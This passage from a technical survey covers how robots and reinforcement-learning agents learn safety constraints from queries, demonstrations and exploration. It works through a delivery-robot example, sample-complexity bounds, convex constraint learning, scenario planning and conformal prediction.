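The path through c is worth 7 and is permitted with probability 1/2, so learning whether c is permitted is worth 3.5. The path through a1 is worth 9 but is permitted with probability only 1/3, so learning whether a1 is permitted is worth 3. A robot with one question should therefore ask about c, even though the path through it is worth less. Learning about both cells is worth 5.33, as in the earlier example where the robot could check each one from its doorway.

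Asking about a2 yields as much information as asking about a1 but is worth nothing, because no answer about a2 would prove that either path is permitted. The value of asking about a2 depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 15, the robot would still wait at first, but hearing that a2 is forbidden would reduce the probability that a1 is forbidden from 2/3 to 1/2. The path through a1 would then be worth 9 − 7.5 = 1.5 on average, so the question about a2 would be worth 1.

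If the robot can ask one question at a time, the best first question depends on the cost of asking. With the original very high penalty, it should proceed as follows:

- If a question costs less than 2, ask about a1, and then about c if a1 is forbidden.
- If it costs between 2 and 3, ask about c, and then about a1 if c is forbidden.
- If it costs between 3 and 3.5, ask only about c.
- If it costs more than 3.5, wait without asking.

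The value of a question depends as much on the probabilities as on the rewards. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, twenty corridor trips raised the probability that c is forbidden to 0.93. At that probability, the question about c would be worth only about 0.5, so the robot should ask about a1 first.

### Asking which side effects are allowed

A household robot may be unsure about dozens of things, and users are unlikely to want to answer a question about each. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents a way to narrow the list. It describes the world by features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. Each feature is free to change, locked, or unknown, and the robot treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

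In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes require opening a door, d2, and either moving one of two boxes or walking round them. There is also a third box and another closed door, but the robot has no reason to ask about them because it would never need to move that box or open that door, whatever the user allowed.

To find the relevant features, the algorithm first plans as if every unknown feature were free to change and lists the features that the best plan changes. It then locks different combinations of the listed features, plans again, and adds any new features that the resulting plans change. It stops when no combinations are left to try. The number of combinations can double with each relevant feature, but the algorithm skips those whose best plan it already knows. In the switch example, it skips 11 of 16 combinations.

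For the delivery robot's new task, the relevant features would be a1 and c, because neither available path uses a2. Zhang and colleagues assume that nothing can be inferred about one feature from the answer about another. That assumption fails in the courtyard, where learning that a2 is permitted would prove that a1 is forbidden.

The robot can then ask about at most k features, all at once. The method chooses them by minimax regret, applied here to questions instead of plans. For each possible question and set of true answers, it computes how much better the robot would have done with a different question. It then picks the question whose largest such loss is smallest.

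With k = 1, minimax regret selects the question about a1, although the question about c has the higher expected value. If the delivery robot asks about a1, the worst case is that a1 is forbidden and c is permitted, so the robot misses a reward of 7. If it asks about c, the worst case is that c is forbidden and a1 is permitted, so it misses a reward of 9.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of ten carpets in a 6 × 6 grid, with one carpet-free route that was always safe. The method found a minimax-regret question every time and needed much less computation than checking every question. A greedy method that added features one step at a time did nearly as well when the robot could ask about very few features or almost all of them. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features.

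Approximations in this search can make a question less useful but can't cause a violation, because the robot acts only on features the user has confirmed. Safety therefore depends on the user's answers and on whether the list of features includes everything the user cares about.

### Finding a safe plan or proving that none exists

The 2018 method starts from a plan that is already safe and tries to improve it. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the robot has no safe plan to start from. Waiting does not count as a solution, because the robot has to achieve its goal. Given a probability that each feature is free, the robot asks about one feature at a time and tries to finish with as few questions as possible on average.

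The robot can stop when all the unknown features that a plan changes turn out to be free, since that plan is then safe. It can also stop when every candidate plan turns out to change at least one locked feature, which proves that no safe plan exists. The candidates are the best plans for each possible combination of free and locked features, so the robot does not have to check every conceivable plan.

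A good question helps the robot both to find a safe route and to prove that none exists. In one of the paper's examples, there are two routes. Both change feature 1, but one also changes feature 2 and the other feature 3. Feature 1 is free to change with probability 0.5, and features 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each. A robot that concentrates on the route most likely to be safe, starting with its most promising feature, asks about feature 2 or 3 first and needs 2.24 questions on average. If it asks about feature 1 first, it needs only 1.7, because half the time feature 1 is locked, which rules out both routes at once.

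Computing the best sequence of questions is too slow for large problems, so Zhang and colleagues score each feature separately. They list the smallest sets of features that would block every route if locked. Here these are feature 1 alone, and features 2 and 3 together. To prove that a safe route exists, the robot has to find at least one free feature in each blocking set. To prove that none exists, it has to find at least one locked feature on each route. A feature's score is

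P(free) × share of blocking sets that contain it + P(locked) × share of routes that contain it

Feature 1 is in one of the two blocking sets and on both routes, so it scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Features 2 and 3 score 0.5 each. The robot updates the sets after each answer.

This score does not account for how likely each ending is. If feature 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, there is probably no safe route, and features 2 and 3 are the likely obstacles. Under this score, the first question is still about feature 1, and the average number of questions is 2.71. A second score estimates how many questions each ending would take and weights the estimates by probability. With this score, the first question is about feature 2 or 3, and the average is 2.09.

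In simulated rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, both scores needed nearly as few questions as the optimal sequence. With 14 carpets, computing the optimal sequence took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than computing either score. The second score came closest to the ideal in a larger room with 40 carpets, where the researchers gave the program only five seconds to list routes and blocking sets.

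For the delivery robot, no safe delivery exists if a1 and c are both forbidden, which has probability 1/3. If the robot only needs to find out whether a safe delivery exists, it should ask about c first. Half the time c is permitted and it can stop, so it needs 1.5 questions on average, compared with 1.67 if it starts with a1. But if it stops there, it takes the path worth 7 without finding out whether the one worth 9 is permitted. Zhang and colleagues suggest continuing with their earlier method to improve the plan if the user will answer more questions.

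### Choosing the next demonstration

A person can answer the robot with a demonstration when the answer is hard to put into words. Suppose the robot asks to see a delivery to the storeroom, for which the route through c is worth 2 more than the next best. If c is permitted, a Boltzmann-rational carrier with β = 1 takes that route on 88 per cent of trips. The robot therefore has a 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 chance of seeing a trip through c, which would prove that c is permitted. One demonstration is worth 0.44 × 7, or about 3.1, compared with 3.5 for a direct answer.

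On a map with many possible starting points, the robot has to estimate which demonstration would be most informative. Bajgar and colleagues do this for unknown rewards, and the same calculation would work with samples from a posterior over constraints:

1. Draw several hypotheses from the posterior.
2. For each hypothesis, simulate what the demonstrator would do from a given starting point.
3. Compute log P(τ | h) − log P(τ) for each simulated trajectory τ, where h is the hypothesis that produced it and P(τ) is the average probability of τ over all the sampled hypotheses.
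4. Average the results to estimate the information gain, and request a demonstration from the starting point with the highest estimate.

Asking for demonstrations where the demonstrator's behaviour is hardest to predict can fail, because the unpredictability may come from the demonstrator's indifference rather than from missing knowledge. Bajgar and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, proposed by Kweon, Hwang and Park in 2023, on a grid with a cell that no one can leave. All actions in that cell have the same effect, so a demonstrator chooses among them at random. The rule repeatedly selected this cell for demonstrations, and the learner learned nothing from them.

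In tests on two kinds of grid, requests based on information gain led to more certain estimates and better policies than the alternatives. A full demonstration was more useful than seeing one action in one state, but single actions from chosen states were more useful than a demonstration with the same number of actions. The better choice therefore depends on whether people find it easier to complete a whole task or to answer many short questions.

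Information about the reward can also be irrelevant to what the robot should do, as with a2 above. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for information about regret. For each action the learner could switch to, they distinguish three cases: it is no better than the current choice, slightly better, or better by at least a set amount. The learner then requests the demonstration expected to reveal most about which case applies. Once it knows the best action in a state, it doesn't need to learn the exact rewards there.

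For constraints in continuous space, Qiu and colleagues build on the Gaussian-process model that Chou, Wang and Berenson used for planning. They want to see a demonstrator press up against the constraint at a point where the model is uncertain, because only such contact shows where the boundary is. The learner can't calculate which start and goal would achieve this, since that depends on the constraint it is trying to learn. It proceeds by guesswork instead:

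1. Draw several plausible constraints from the Gaussian process.
2. On the boundary of each one, find the point where the model is most uncertain.
3. Place a start and a goal so that the direct route between them would pass just inside the suspected obstacle near that point, which forces the demonstrator to bend round it.
4. Place a second start and goal along the direction that leads into the obstacle, in case the boundary curves the other way.
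5. Collect the demonstrations, update the model and repeat.

In simulations of a wheeled robot and a quadrotor drone, and on a real seven-joint arm, this method gave more accurate constraints than choosing starts and goals at random. The learner doesn't have to enter uncertain states itself, and it needs no examples of unsafe behaviour. However, a start or goal it proposes may be forbidden, and the demonstrator would then have to refuse. The method also assumes that the demonstrator's route is locally optimal, so a driver who habitually stays farther from obstacles than necessary would mislead it.

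### Trying options that may be forbidden

Violating a constraint is sometimes the quickest way to learn it, and doing so in a simulator can be harmless. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) considers a car manufacturer that wants to choose, from a set of ready-made driving programs, the fastest one that people consider safe and comfortable. The manufacturer can easily compute each program's reward, but has to ask people about the constraint. In simulation, it may test programs that violate the constraint, as long as its final choice satisfies it.

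Each option is a list x of d numerical features. Its reward θ · x is known, and it is permitted if φ · x is at most 0, where the weights φ are unknown. Trying an option gives a noisy measurement of φ · x. Because all the options share the same weights, trying one can also give information about the others.

Their algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), keeps a confidence interval for the constraint value of every option. An option is almost certainly forbidden if its whole interval is above 0, and almost certainly permitted if none of it is. ACOL also discards every option with a lower reward than the best one it is confident is permitted. It chooses tests that reduce its uncertainty about the remaining options, and stops when none are left.

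Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of tests needed to guarantee the right choice with high probability is at most proportional to d / C², where C is the distance from 0 to the nearest constraint value. Halving C quadruples the bound. In the driving simulation, ACOL needed about 100,000 tests, fewer than the other methods with a guarantee but still far too many to ask of people. A simplified version needed about 1,000 when its confidence intervals were narrowed by trial and error. It had no guarantee, but it still found the right program unless the intervals were too narrow.

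Robots are often also uncertain about where their actions will take them. Many constraint learners assume an accurate simulator that can start from any state. Yue and colleagues remove this assumption, so the agent has to travel to a state to learn about it. In each state it visits, it observes both where its own action leads and what the expert would do there.

The first exploration strategy, BEAR, computes an upper bound on the error in the estimated cost of each state-action pair. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to that pair. BEAR then temporarily replaces the task reward with this bound and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that goes where the possible error is largest. After exploring with that policy, it updates the bounds and repeats.

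Yue and colleagues prove that, with high probability, BEAR reaches accuracy ε after a number of samples of at most the order of

σ² S A / ((1 − γ)² ε²)

apart from logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is the discount factor. Halving the permitted error ε quadruples the bound. The factor σ also grows with 1 / (1 − γ)², so looking twice as far ahead can multiply the bound by about 64. It grows further if the expert's action is only slightly better or worse than an alternative. For a 7 × 7 grid with four moves, γ = 0.9, rewards and costs of at most 1, a smallest nonzero advantage of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹³ samples. It is a ceiling for the worst case, not a forecast.

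The second strategy, PCSE, explores only with policies that could still be optimal. These must have an estimated reward close to the best available and an estimated cost at most slightly above the limit. PCSE's bound is never worse than BEAR's, and on four grid maps it learned from fewer samples than BEAR and four standard exploration strategies.

Neither strategy would show whether the basement is forbidden. The agent observes its own movements and the expert's choices, but never the true costs. The guarantee concerns the set of minimal constraints that explain the expert's choices, and these constraints do not forbid places the expert had no reason to enter. The learned constraint therefore remained incomplete on two of the four maps. With either strategy, the agent may also break the true constraint while exploring. BEAR sends it to poorly known states without regard to safety, and PCSE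 limits only the estimated cost, with an extra allowance for error.

### Expanding a known safe region

When violations are unacceptable even during learning, the agent can start from states it knows to be safe and expand outwards. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this with a Gaussian process. As before, let g(x) be at most 0 where x is permitted. The agent needs at least one safe starting point and a measurement of g, which can be noisy, at every point it visits. The measurement must show how close the agent is to the limit, so a yes-or-no signal is not enough.

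The expansion relies on a bound on how quickly g can change. Suppose a cart may not go anywhere steeper than a certain slope, and g is the slope minus the limit, in degrees. At its current position, the Gaussian process gives a confidence interval for g from −6 to −4. If g rises by at most 1 degree per metre, everywhere within 4 metres must be permitted. In general, if u(x) is the upper end of the interval at a safe point x, and L is the greatest possible rate of change, then another point x′ is safe if

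u(x) + L × (distance from x to x′) ≤ 0

The cart can now take a measurement anywhere in this larger region. SafeOpt considers points where a measurement could enlarge the safe region and points that might have the highest reward. It measures whichever of these has the widest confidence interval. It then recomputes the intervals and repeats the process, entering only states it has classified as safe.

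This is safe with high probability, assuming that the rate of change never exceeds L and that g is smooth enough for the Gaussian process's confidence intervals to be valid. If the slope can rise by 2 degrees per metre, the forbidden ground may begin 2 metres away, well inside the region that the cart treats as safe. A larger L protects against this but makes the region grow more slowly.

Demonstrated states are natural starting points under hard constraints, but a visit only shows that g was at most 0, so the agent still has to measure how far g is below 0. The method also can't cross forbidden states to reach safe states beyond them. Lindner and colleagues tried a simpler rule that chooses only options it is confident are permitted. It got stuck in every experiment except one built so that the permitted options were next to each other, and even there it needed many more tests than ACOL.

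Smoothness is plausible for slopes, temperatures and forces, where a robot gets some warning before it reaches a limit. It gets no such warning of a ban on entering a particular room unless it can measure its distance from a known boundary. If a ban of this kind might apply to cell c, no measurement outside c can show the delivery robot that it may enter, so the robot has to ask someone or see someone else use the cell.

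## How much data a safety guarantee needs

A guarantee about a learned constraint can concern the constraint's accuracy, the safety of the agent that uses it, or the reward the agent gives up. A guarantee of one doesn't imply the others. A delivery robot that always waits is safe, however wrong it is about the building, but it earns no reward. A robot that is right about 999 cells out of 1,000 breaks a rule on every trip if the remaining cell lies on its best route. A robot that wrongly believes a2 is permitted loses nothing as long as its tasks never lead through a2.

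Inverse constrained reinforcement learning has few guarantees of accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues note in their work on counterfactuals. The exploration bound by Yue and colleagues is one, but it covers only minimal constraints. Safety is easier to guarantee if the learner permits only what it can prove to be safe. More data then mainly reduces how much reward the agent loses.

### The tightest box around the safe examples

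Suppose the safe states form a box, meaning each of d measurements, such as the height of a robot's hand, must stay between two limits. The learner permits the smallest box that contains all the safe examples it has seen. The true box also contains those examples, so the learned box always lies inside it. The learner can therefore err only by forbidding states that are safe, and the robot is safe from the first example on.

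The lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) show how quickly such a box fills up in two dimensions. The argument for d dimensions is the same:

1. Along the inside of each of the true box's 2d sides, mark off a strip that a random example hits with probability ε/(2d).
2. If every strip contains an example, the learned box reaches into all of them. Whatever it misses lies in the strips, which have a total probability of at most ε.
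3. All m examples miss a given strip with probability (1 − ε/(2d))ᵐ, which is at most exp(−mε/(2d)).
4. The probability that at least one strip stays empty is at most 2d times as large. It is no more than δ if

m ≥ (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ)

With d = 2 and ε = δ = 0.05, this gives 80 × ln 80, or 351 examples. With probability at least 0.95, the learner wrongly excludes at most 5 per cent of the safe states that the task calls for. A six-dimensional box needs 1,316 examples. Chou and colleagues recovered such a box almost completely from seven demonstrations, but they chose demonstrations that pushed against its limits.

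Safety here depends on the safe set being a box along the chosen measurements and on every example being safe. The number of examples needed is also valid only if they are drawn independently from the task the robot will perform. A hundred consecutive states from one trajectory provide much less information than a hundred independent ones.

A change of task can therefore reduce the robot's reward, but not its safety. If people demonstrate clearing a table and the robot then has to stack shelves, it may need hand positions that nobody showed. It could refuse far more than 5 per cent of the safe positions it needs, but it would still never leave the true box.

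### Why this fails for other shapes

The argument works because there is always a single smallest box that contains the examples. A class of sets is called intersection-closed if the overlap of any two members is also a member. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) lists boxes, linear subspaces and intersections of half-spaces (shapes with flat sides and no dents) among such classes. For all of these, the learner can permit the smallest member that contains the examples, a rule known as the Closure algorithm. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that the Closure algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to (D + ln(1/δ))/ε, and that no other algorithm can beat this by more than a constant factor. D is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the class can divide into safe and unsafe in every possible way. For boxes, D is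 2d.

The pattern does not hold for obstacles. If the safe set is everything outside one forbidden box, the overlap of two such sets is everything outside two boxes, which is not in the class. Suppose one metre of a ten-metre hallway is forbidden and people use only the two ends. The forbidden stretch could run from metre 3 to metre 4 or from metre 5 to metre 6, and neither hypothesis is more cautious. A learner that picks the wrong one will both avoid safe ground and enter forbidden ground. Ordinary learning theory can still limit how often the learner is wrong, but only while places are visited as often as they were in the demonstrations. If a new task leads through the middle of the hallway, an error that used to be rare can cause a violation on every trip.

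Staying inside the guaranteed-safe set avoids this problem, but that set may contain little more than the demonstrated states. The class of all sets of grid cells is intersection-closed, but its D equals the number of cells, so the number of examples needed grows with the size of the map.

### Convex Constraint Learning

Under cumulative constraints, the set of safe policies is convex because any mixture of safe policies is also safe. Lindner and colleagues use this property in Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). The demonstrators obey the same constraints but may pursue different rewards, which the learner does not know.

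CoCoRL summarises a policy π by d features of the states and actions it produces. The vector f(π) contains the expected discounted total of each feature. Every cost function is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights φⱼ, so the policy's expected total cost is Jⱼ(π) = φⱼ · f(π). The method permits every policy whose feature vector lies in the convex hull of the demonstrators' vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If f(π) = Σ λᵢ f(πᵢ), where the weights λᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, then

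Jⱼ(π) = Σ λᵢ Jⱼ(πᵢ) ≤ Σ λᵢ ξⱼ = ξⱼ

because each demonstrator's cost is at most the limit ξⱼ. The policy π is therefore safe, even if the demonstrators pursued their own goals badly.

With few features, the hull can contain behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Suppose one safe driver speeds 10 per cent of the time and tailgates 2 per cent of the time, while another speeds 2 per cent and tailgates 12 per cent. Any policy with 6 per cent speeding and 7 per cent tailgating is safe, whatever route it takes. A policy that never does either is outside the hull, because the method does not assume that less of a feature is safer. A designer who knew that less was safer could add such policies to the permitted set.

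CoCoRL describes the hull's faces as linear inequalities, which an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm then uses as its constraints. If the hull has too many faces, CoCoRL builds it from fewer demonstrations, which makes the hull smaller but keeps it safe.

Lindner and colleagues prove further results that need different assumptions:

| Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Every policy in the hull is safe | Safe demonstrators, costs that are weighted sums of known features, exact feature vectors |
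| No larger set is certain to be safe | Nothing further known about rewards or constraints |
| Some policies outside the hull are certainly unsafe | Optimal demonstrators, rewards that are weighted sums of the features, each of which ranks at least two demonstrators differently |
| The loss of reward falls to zero | Optimal or Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, rewards that are weighted sums of the features, new rewards from the same distribution as the old |
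| Costs exceed their limits by at most ε, with high probability | Enough trajectories from each demonstrator to estimate the feature vectors |

No larger set is certain to be safe, because the true limits might coincide with the faces of the hull. The demonstrators could still have been optimal under those limits, for example if their rewards were the same everywhere.

Stronger assumptions about rewards let the learner identify unsafe policies too. Suppose there is one feature, and two demonstrators chose policies with feature values of 2 and 5. If the second demonstrator wanted as much of the feature as possible, values above 5 must be forbidden, or that demonstrator would have chosen one. Likewise, values below 2 must be forbidden if the first wanted as little as possible. With more features, there may still be a large region of policies that the learner can't classify as safe or unsafe.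 Lindner and colleagues suggest using this region to decide what to ask about next.

### When the loss of reward disappears

A policy in the hull may earn less than the best safe policy, and the difference is called regret. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, some corner of the true safe set gives the highest safe reward. Let p(v) be the probability that corner v is best for a randomly drawn reward. After k optimal demonstrations, the agent can have regret on a new task only if the best corner for that task has not appeared yet. The probability of this is at most

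Σ p(v) (1 − p(v))ᵏ, summed over all corners v.

To bring this below δ when there are N corners, the theorem requires

k ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − δ/N)

With 10 corners and δ = 0.1, that is ln 0.01 / ln 0.99, or 459 demonstrations. But 37 are enough, because no term in the sum can exceed 0.01 once k reaches 37, whatever the probabilities are.

The number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features. A box in ten dimensions has 20 sides but 1,024 corners. For that many corners, the theorem requires about 95,000 demonstrations and the direct calculation about 3,800. If the learner could assume the set was a box, it would need 1,060 examples to cover 90 per cent of what its tasks require, with probability 0.9, because it would only have to locate the sides. The two learners' losses are not quite comparable, but the difference shows how much an assumption about shape can reduce the data needed.

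The theorem for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators replaces the δ/N in the denominator with exp(−βd/(1 − γ)). With β = 1, four features and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the 10 corners would require about 10¹⁸ demonstrations. The proof also uses a probability density where it needs a probability. In a continuous set of policies, a noisy demonstrator almost never lands exactly on a corner, so the proof does not show that regret reaches zero after that many demonstrations. Regret still shrinks towards zero with more data, because demonstrations eventually land close to every corner.

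### Estimating a demonstrator's averages

The guarantee of safety requires each demonstrator's exact feature vector, and one trip does not reveal how often a driver speeds on average. With estimated vectors, CoCoRL guarantees only that costs exceed their limits by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For k demonstrators and n constraints, the theorem requires more than

d ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ))

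trajectories from each demonstrator. With 200 demonstrators, four features, four constraints, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 19,400. The proof leaves out a square, however. The inequality behind it uses the squared range of a trajectory's total cost, which can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) when each step costs at most 1. With the square, the requirement becomes ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²), or about 48,400 trajectories per demonstrator.

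To avoid exceeding the limits at all, the learner can draw a confidence region around each estimated vector and permit only policies that lie in the hull wherever the true vectors fall within these regions. This is safe with high probability but takes a lot of computation when there are many features. If each person provides only a few trajectories, the regions may be so large that no policy qualifies.

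### Gridworlds and a busy intersection

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10 × 10 grids with 20 goals, 10 cells where visits were limited, and four cost limits. They compared it with three methods that infer rewards or penalties from the demonstrations, and with an idealised imitator that picks the best demonstrated policy for each new reward. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL always stayed within the limits, and its reward approached the best safe reward with more demonstrations. None of the reward-based methods learned to be safe.

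The imitator matched CoCoRL on these grids until the dynamics changed. The demonstrators had learned in a world where one action in five was random, and the researchers then removed the randomness. This changed how often the old policies visited the limited cells, and some broke the limits. CoCoRL stayed safe because it transfers the limits on the features and computes a new policy that meets them.

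In a driving simulation, CoCoRL had to steer a car across a four-way intersection. It received four features: speeding, driving too close to another car, colliding and leaving the road. In one test, the demonstrations showed only left and right turns, and the car then had to drive straight on. In another, CoCoRL learned among defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. It obeyed the limits in both tests, and with about 200 demonstrations it also got high rewards. With fewer demonstrations, the optimiser sometimes found no policy in the hull, in which case the car stood still before the intersection and received no reward.

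In this experiment, a policy could collide in up to 5 per cent of steps and speed in up to 20 per cent and still count as safe, because CoCoRL guarantees compliance with the same limits the demonstrators kept to. All the demonstrations came from simulated drivers, and each setting had only five random seeds.

### Learning a constraint or a penalty

A learner can simplify its task by treating the constraint as a penalty in the reward. Lindner and colleagues show that this may fail even if the task stays the same. Suppose an agent has two actions and may use each at most half the time. The only safe policy chooses between them at random with equal probability. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must value both actions equally, so always taking the first action is also optimal, even though it breaks the limit on that action. If one action earns more in a second task, no single penalty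 can explain the safe behaviour in both tasks.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what happens when the agent moves to a new environment. They assume a known reward, optimal behaviour and a finite number of states. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed for accuracy ε grows with 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) for learning a penalty and with 1/((1 − γ)⁶ε²) for learning a separate constraint, so at γ = 0.9 the second is about 100 times as large, apart from other constants. The extra factor comes from estimating which actions would have earned more than the expert's. Because both are upper bounds for the same sampling strategy, they don't prove that learning a constraint always takes more data.

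The penalty needs less data but is less safe in new tasks, where it can be too small, as in the earlier example of a forbidden short cut. Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint keeps the agent away from every action that would have brought more reward than the expert's choice in both the old and the new environment. This guarantee does not cover the delivery robot's basement or constraints with a positive threshold. With a positive threshold, a learned cost function still holds up better than a penalty when the reward changes.

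A separate theorem bounds the reward lost after the move. It assumes that the true constraint stays the same and that every permitted state has at least some minimum probability of being visited, which the researchers encourage by rewarding randomness in the policy. The loss is then small if the learned cost works well for the new reward under the old dynamics, and either the dynamics have changed little or the learned cost is accurate. Learned rewards have no comparable guarantee without further restrictions. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that if the reward can be any function of states and actions, a reward learned in one environment does not generally carry over to slightly different dynamics with arbitrary constraints.

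Yue and colleagues tested both approaches on four 7 × 7 grids. In the new environments, they raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and the share of random actions from 5 to 10 per cent. The penalty method learned faster at first but broke the constraint after the change. The constraint method's cost fell to zero and its reward approached the expert's. Because a larger goal reward can outweigh a fixed penalty, the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

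### Planning against sampled constraints

A planner that uses the scenario approach, as in the earlier drone experiment, obeys every constraint it samples from its posterior. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes the main result, which limits the probability that the plan breaks another constraint drawn from the same distribution. For a plan with q adjustable numbers, this probability is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if the number of sampled constraints is at least

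(2/ε) (ln(1/β) + q)

A route made of ten points in a plane has q = 20. With ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the planner needs 1,077 samples. Halving ε would double that number, while reducing β to one in a million would raise it only to 1,353.

These samples require computation rather than more demonstrations. The bound therefore limits the risk calculated from the posterior, and the actual risk can be much higher if the posterior is wrong. A wide posterior also makes the planner very cautious. If the delivery robot's six surviving hypotheses are equally likely, each sample has a 1 in 2 chance of permitting the basement path. The chance that five samples all permit it is 1 in 32, so with a thousand samples the robot practically always waits.

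*Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) sets out the other assumptions. The samples must be independent, every set of samples must leave some feasible plan, and the best plan must be unique. The problem must also be convex, meaning that any point between two permitted plans is also a permitted plan. Each of these assumptions can fail with learned constraints. Successive samples from a Markov chain resemble each other, and the drone in the earlier experiment ran out of feasible routes. Obstacles make the problem non-convex, because a path halfway between one that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right goes through the obstacle.

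A simple test works without convexity. The planner chooses a plan, then checks it against new independent samples. If the plan violates no constraint in 135 samples, its risk under the posterior is at most 5 per cent, with confidence 0.999. The required number of samples does not depend on the plan's complexity, but a planner that tests many plans and keeps one that passes needs more samples.

If obeying every sample is too restrictive, the planner can drop some and draw more to compensate. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) notes that the plan can then approach the best one the chance constraint allows. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) applies the scenario bound to whole policies and shows that the bound still holds if the planner replaces each sampled constraint with a more cautious approximation.

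### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold for a learned danger score without assuming that the score is accurate or that the forbidden region has a particular shape. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies it to a robot that might spill a bottle. A backup controller should take over whenever the next few planned actions are likely to cause a spill. The researchers calibrate the threshold on recorded actions that caused spills.

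Suppose they have 19 such recordings and set the alarm to go off at the lowest danger score among them. The alarm would miss a new spill-causing sequence only if that sequence's score were the lowest of all 20, which has a probability of at most 1 in 20. The alarm therefore catches at least 95 per cent of such sequences on average. This requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. But the catch rate varies with the 19 recordings used, and if no two scores are equal, there is a 14 per cent chance that the threshold catches fewer than 90 per cent of new cases.

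Calibrating the alarm requires examples of the forbidden states it should detect, and safe demonstrations contain none. With only safe demonstrations, the same method can limit how often the robot refuses to enter a safe state, but not how often it enters a forbidden one. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses occasional human feedback.

*CPED-NCBFs* (2025) applies conformal prediction to control barrier functions that neural networks learn from expert demonstrations. It uses validation data to bound how badly a network violates the conditions for a barrier, and sets a safety margin to match. The validation data include states labelled unsafe. If the learner assigned those labels only because no demonstration visited those states, the guarantee covers how well the network fits the labels, not whether the states are actually forbidden.

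Robots that explore or change tasks encounter new kinds of states, so their old and new cases are not exchangeable. Adaptive conformal prediction tightens the threshold after a mistake and loosens it slightly after a success, which brings the long-run error rate close to a target. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this method while an agent is still collecting data, and *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) applies it to safety monitoring during operation. These adjustments require the robot to observe whether it was right, which it can do harmlessly when predicting where a pedestrian will walk but not when checking a hidden rule about cell c.

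## When the assumptions behind the inference are wrong

A posterior can concentrate on a wrong hypothesis because Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that people will take the corridor on 50 per cent of trips and another predicts 40 per cent, but people take it on 90 trips out of 100. Both hypotheses are badly wrong, but the first makes these data (0.5/0.4)⁹⁰ × (0.5/0.6)¹⁰, or about 85 million, times as likely as the second does, so a learner that began with equal probabilities becomes almost certain of the first. In general, if the truth lies outside the hypothesis class, more data concentrate the posterior on the hypotheses that predict least badly.

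A constraint learner can be misspecified even when the constraints it considers include the right set of forbidden cells. Its predictions also depend on assumptions about what the demonstrators wanted, how reliably they chose, which options they had and how their actions affected the world, and most methods fix these assumptions in advance. The forum post *Misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* argues that outside very narrow domains, nobody will ever have a completely accurate model of how people's preferences produce their behaviour. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes conditions that determine which errors each standard model of behaviour can tolerate, but its results are about learning rewards rather than constraints.

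### Mistaken values and mistaken β

Suppose nothing in the delivery robot's building is forbidden, and people avoid the courtyard because it is often wet. They value the courtyard route at 7 and the corridor at 8, but the robot assumes they value the courtyard route at 10. With β = 1, three corridor trips raise the robot's confidence that something is forbidden from 87.5 per cent under its prior to more than 99.9 per cent. If the robot used the correct value of 7, its confidence would rise only to 95 per cent, and the probability it gives to the whole courtyard being permitted would be 0.12 instead of 0.0007.

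Whether more trips correct this error depends on how people choose their routes. If they really choose with β = 1, they cross the courtyard on about 24 per cent of trips, and the first crossing proves that both cells are permitted. If they almost always take their favourite route, the robot may never see a crossing.

A mistaken value can also leave a robot unsure about a real prohibition. Suppose the basement route is worth 9 to people, and they avoid it only because c is forbidden. After three trips, a robot that assumes the value is 6 gives a probability of 0.59 that c is forbidden, compared with 0.98 if it had assumed 9.

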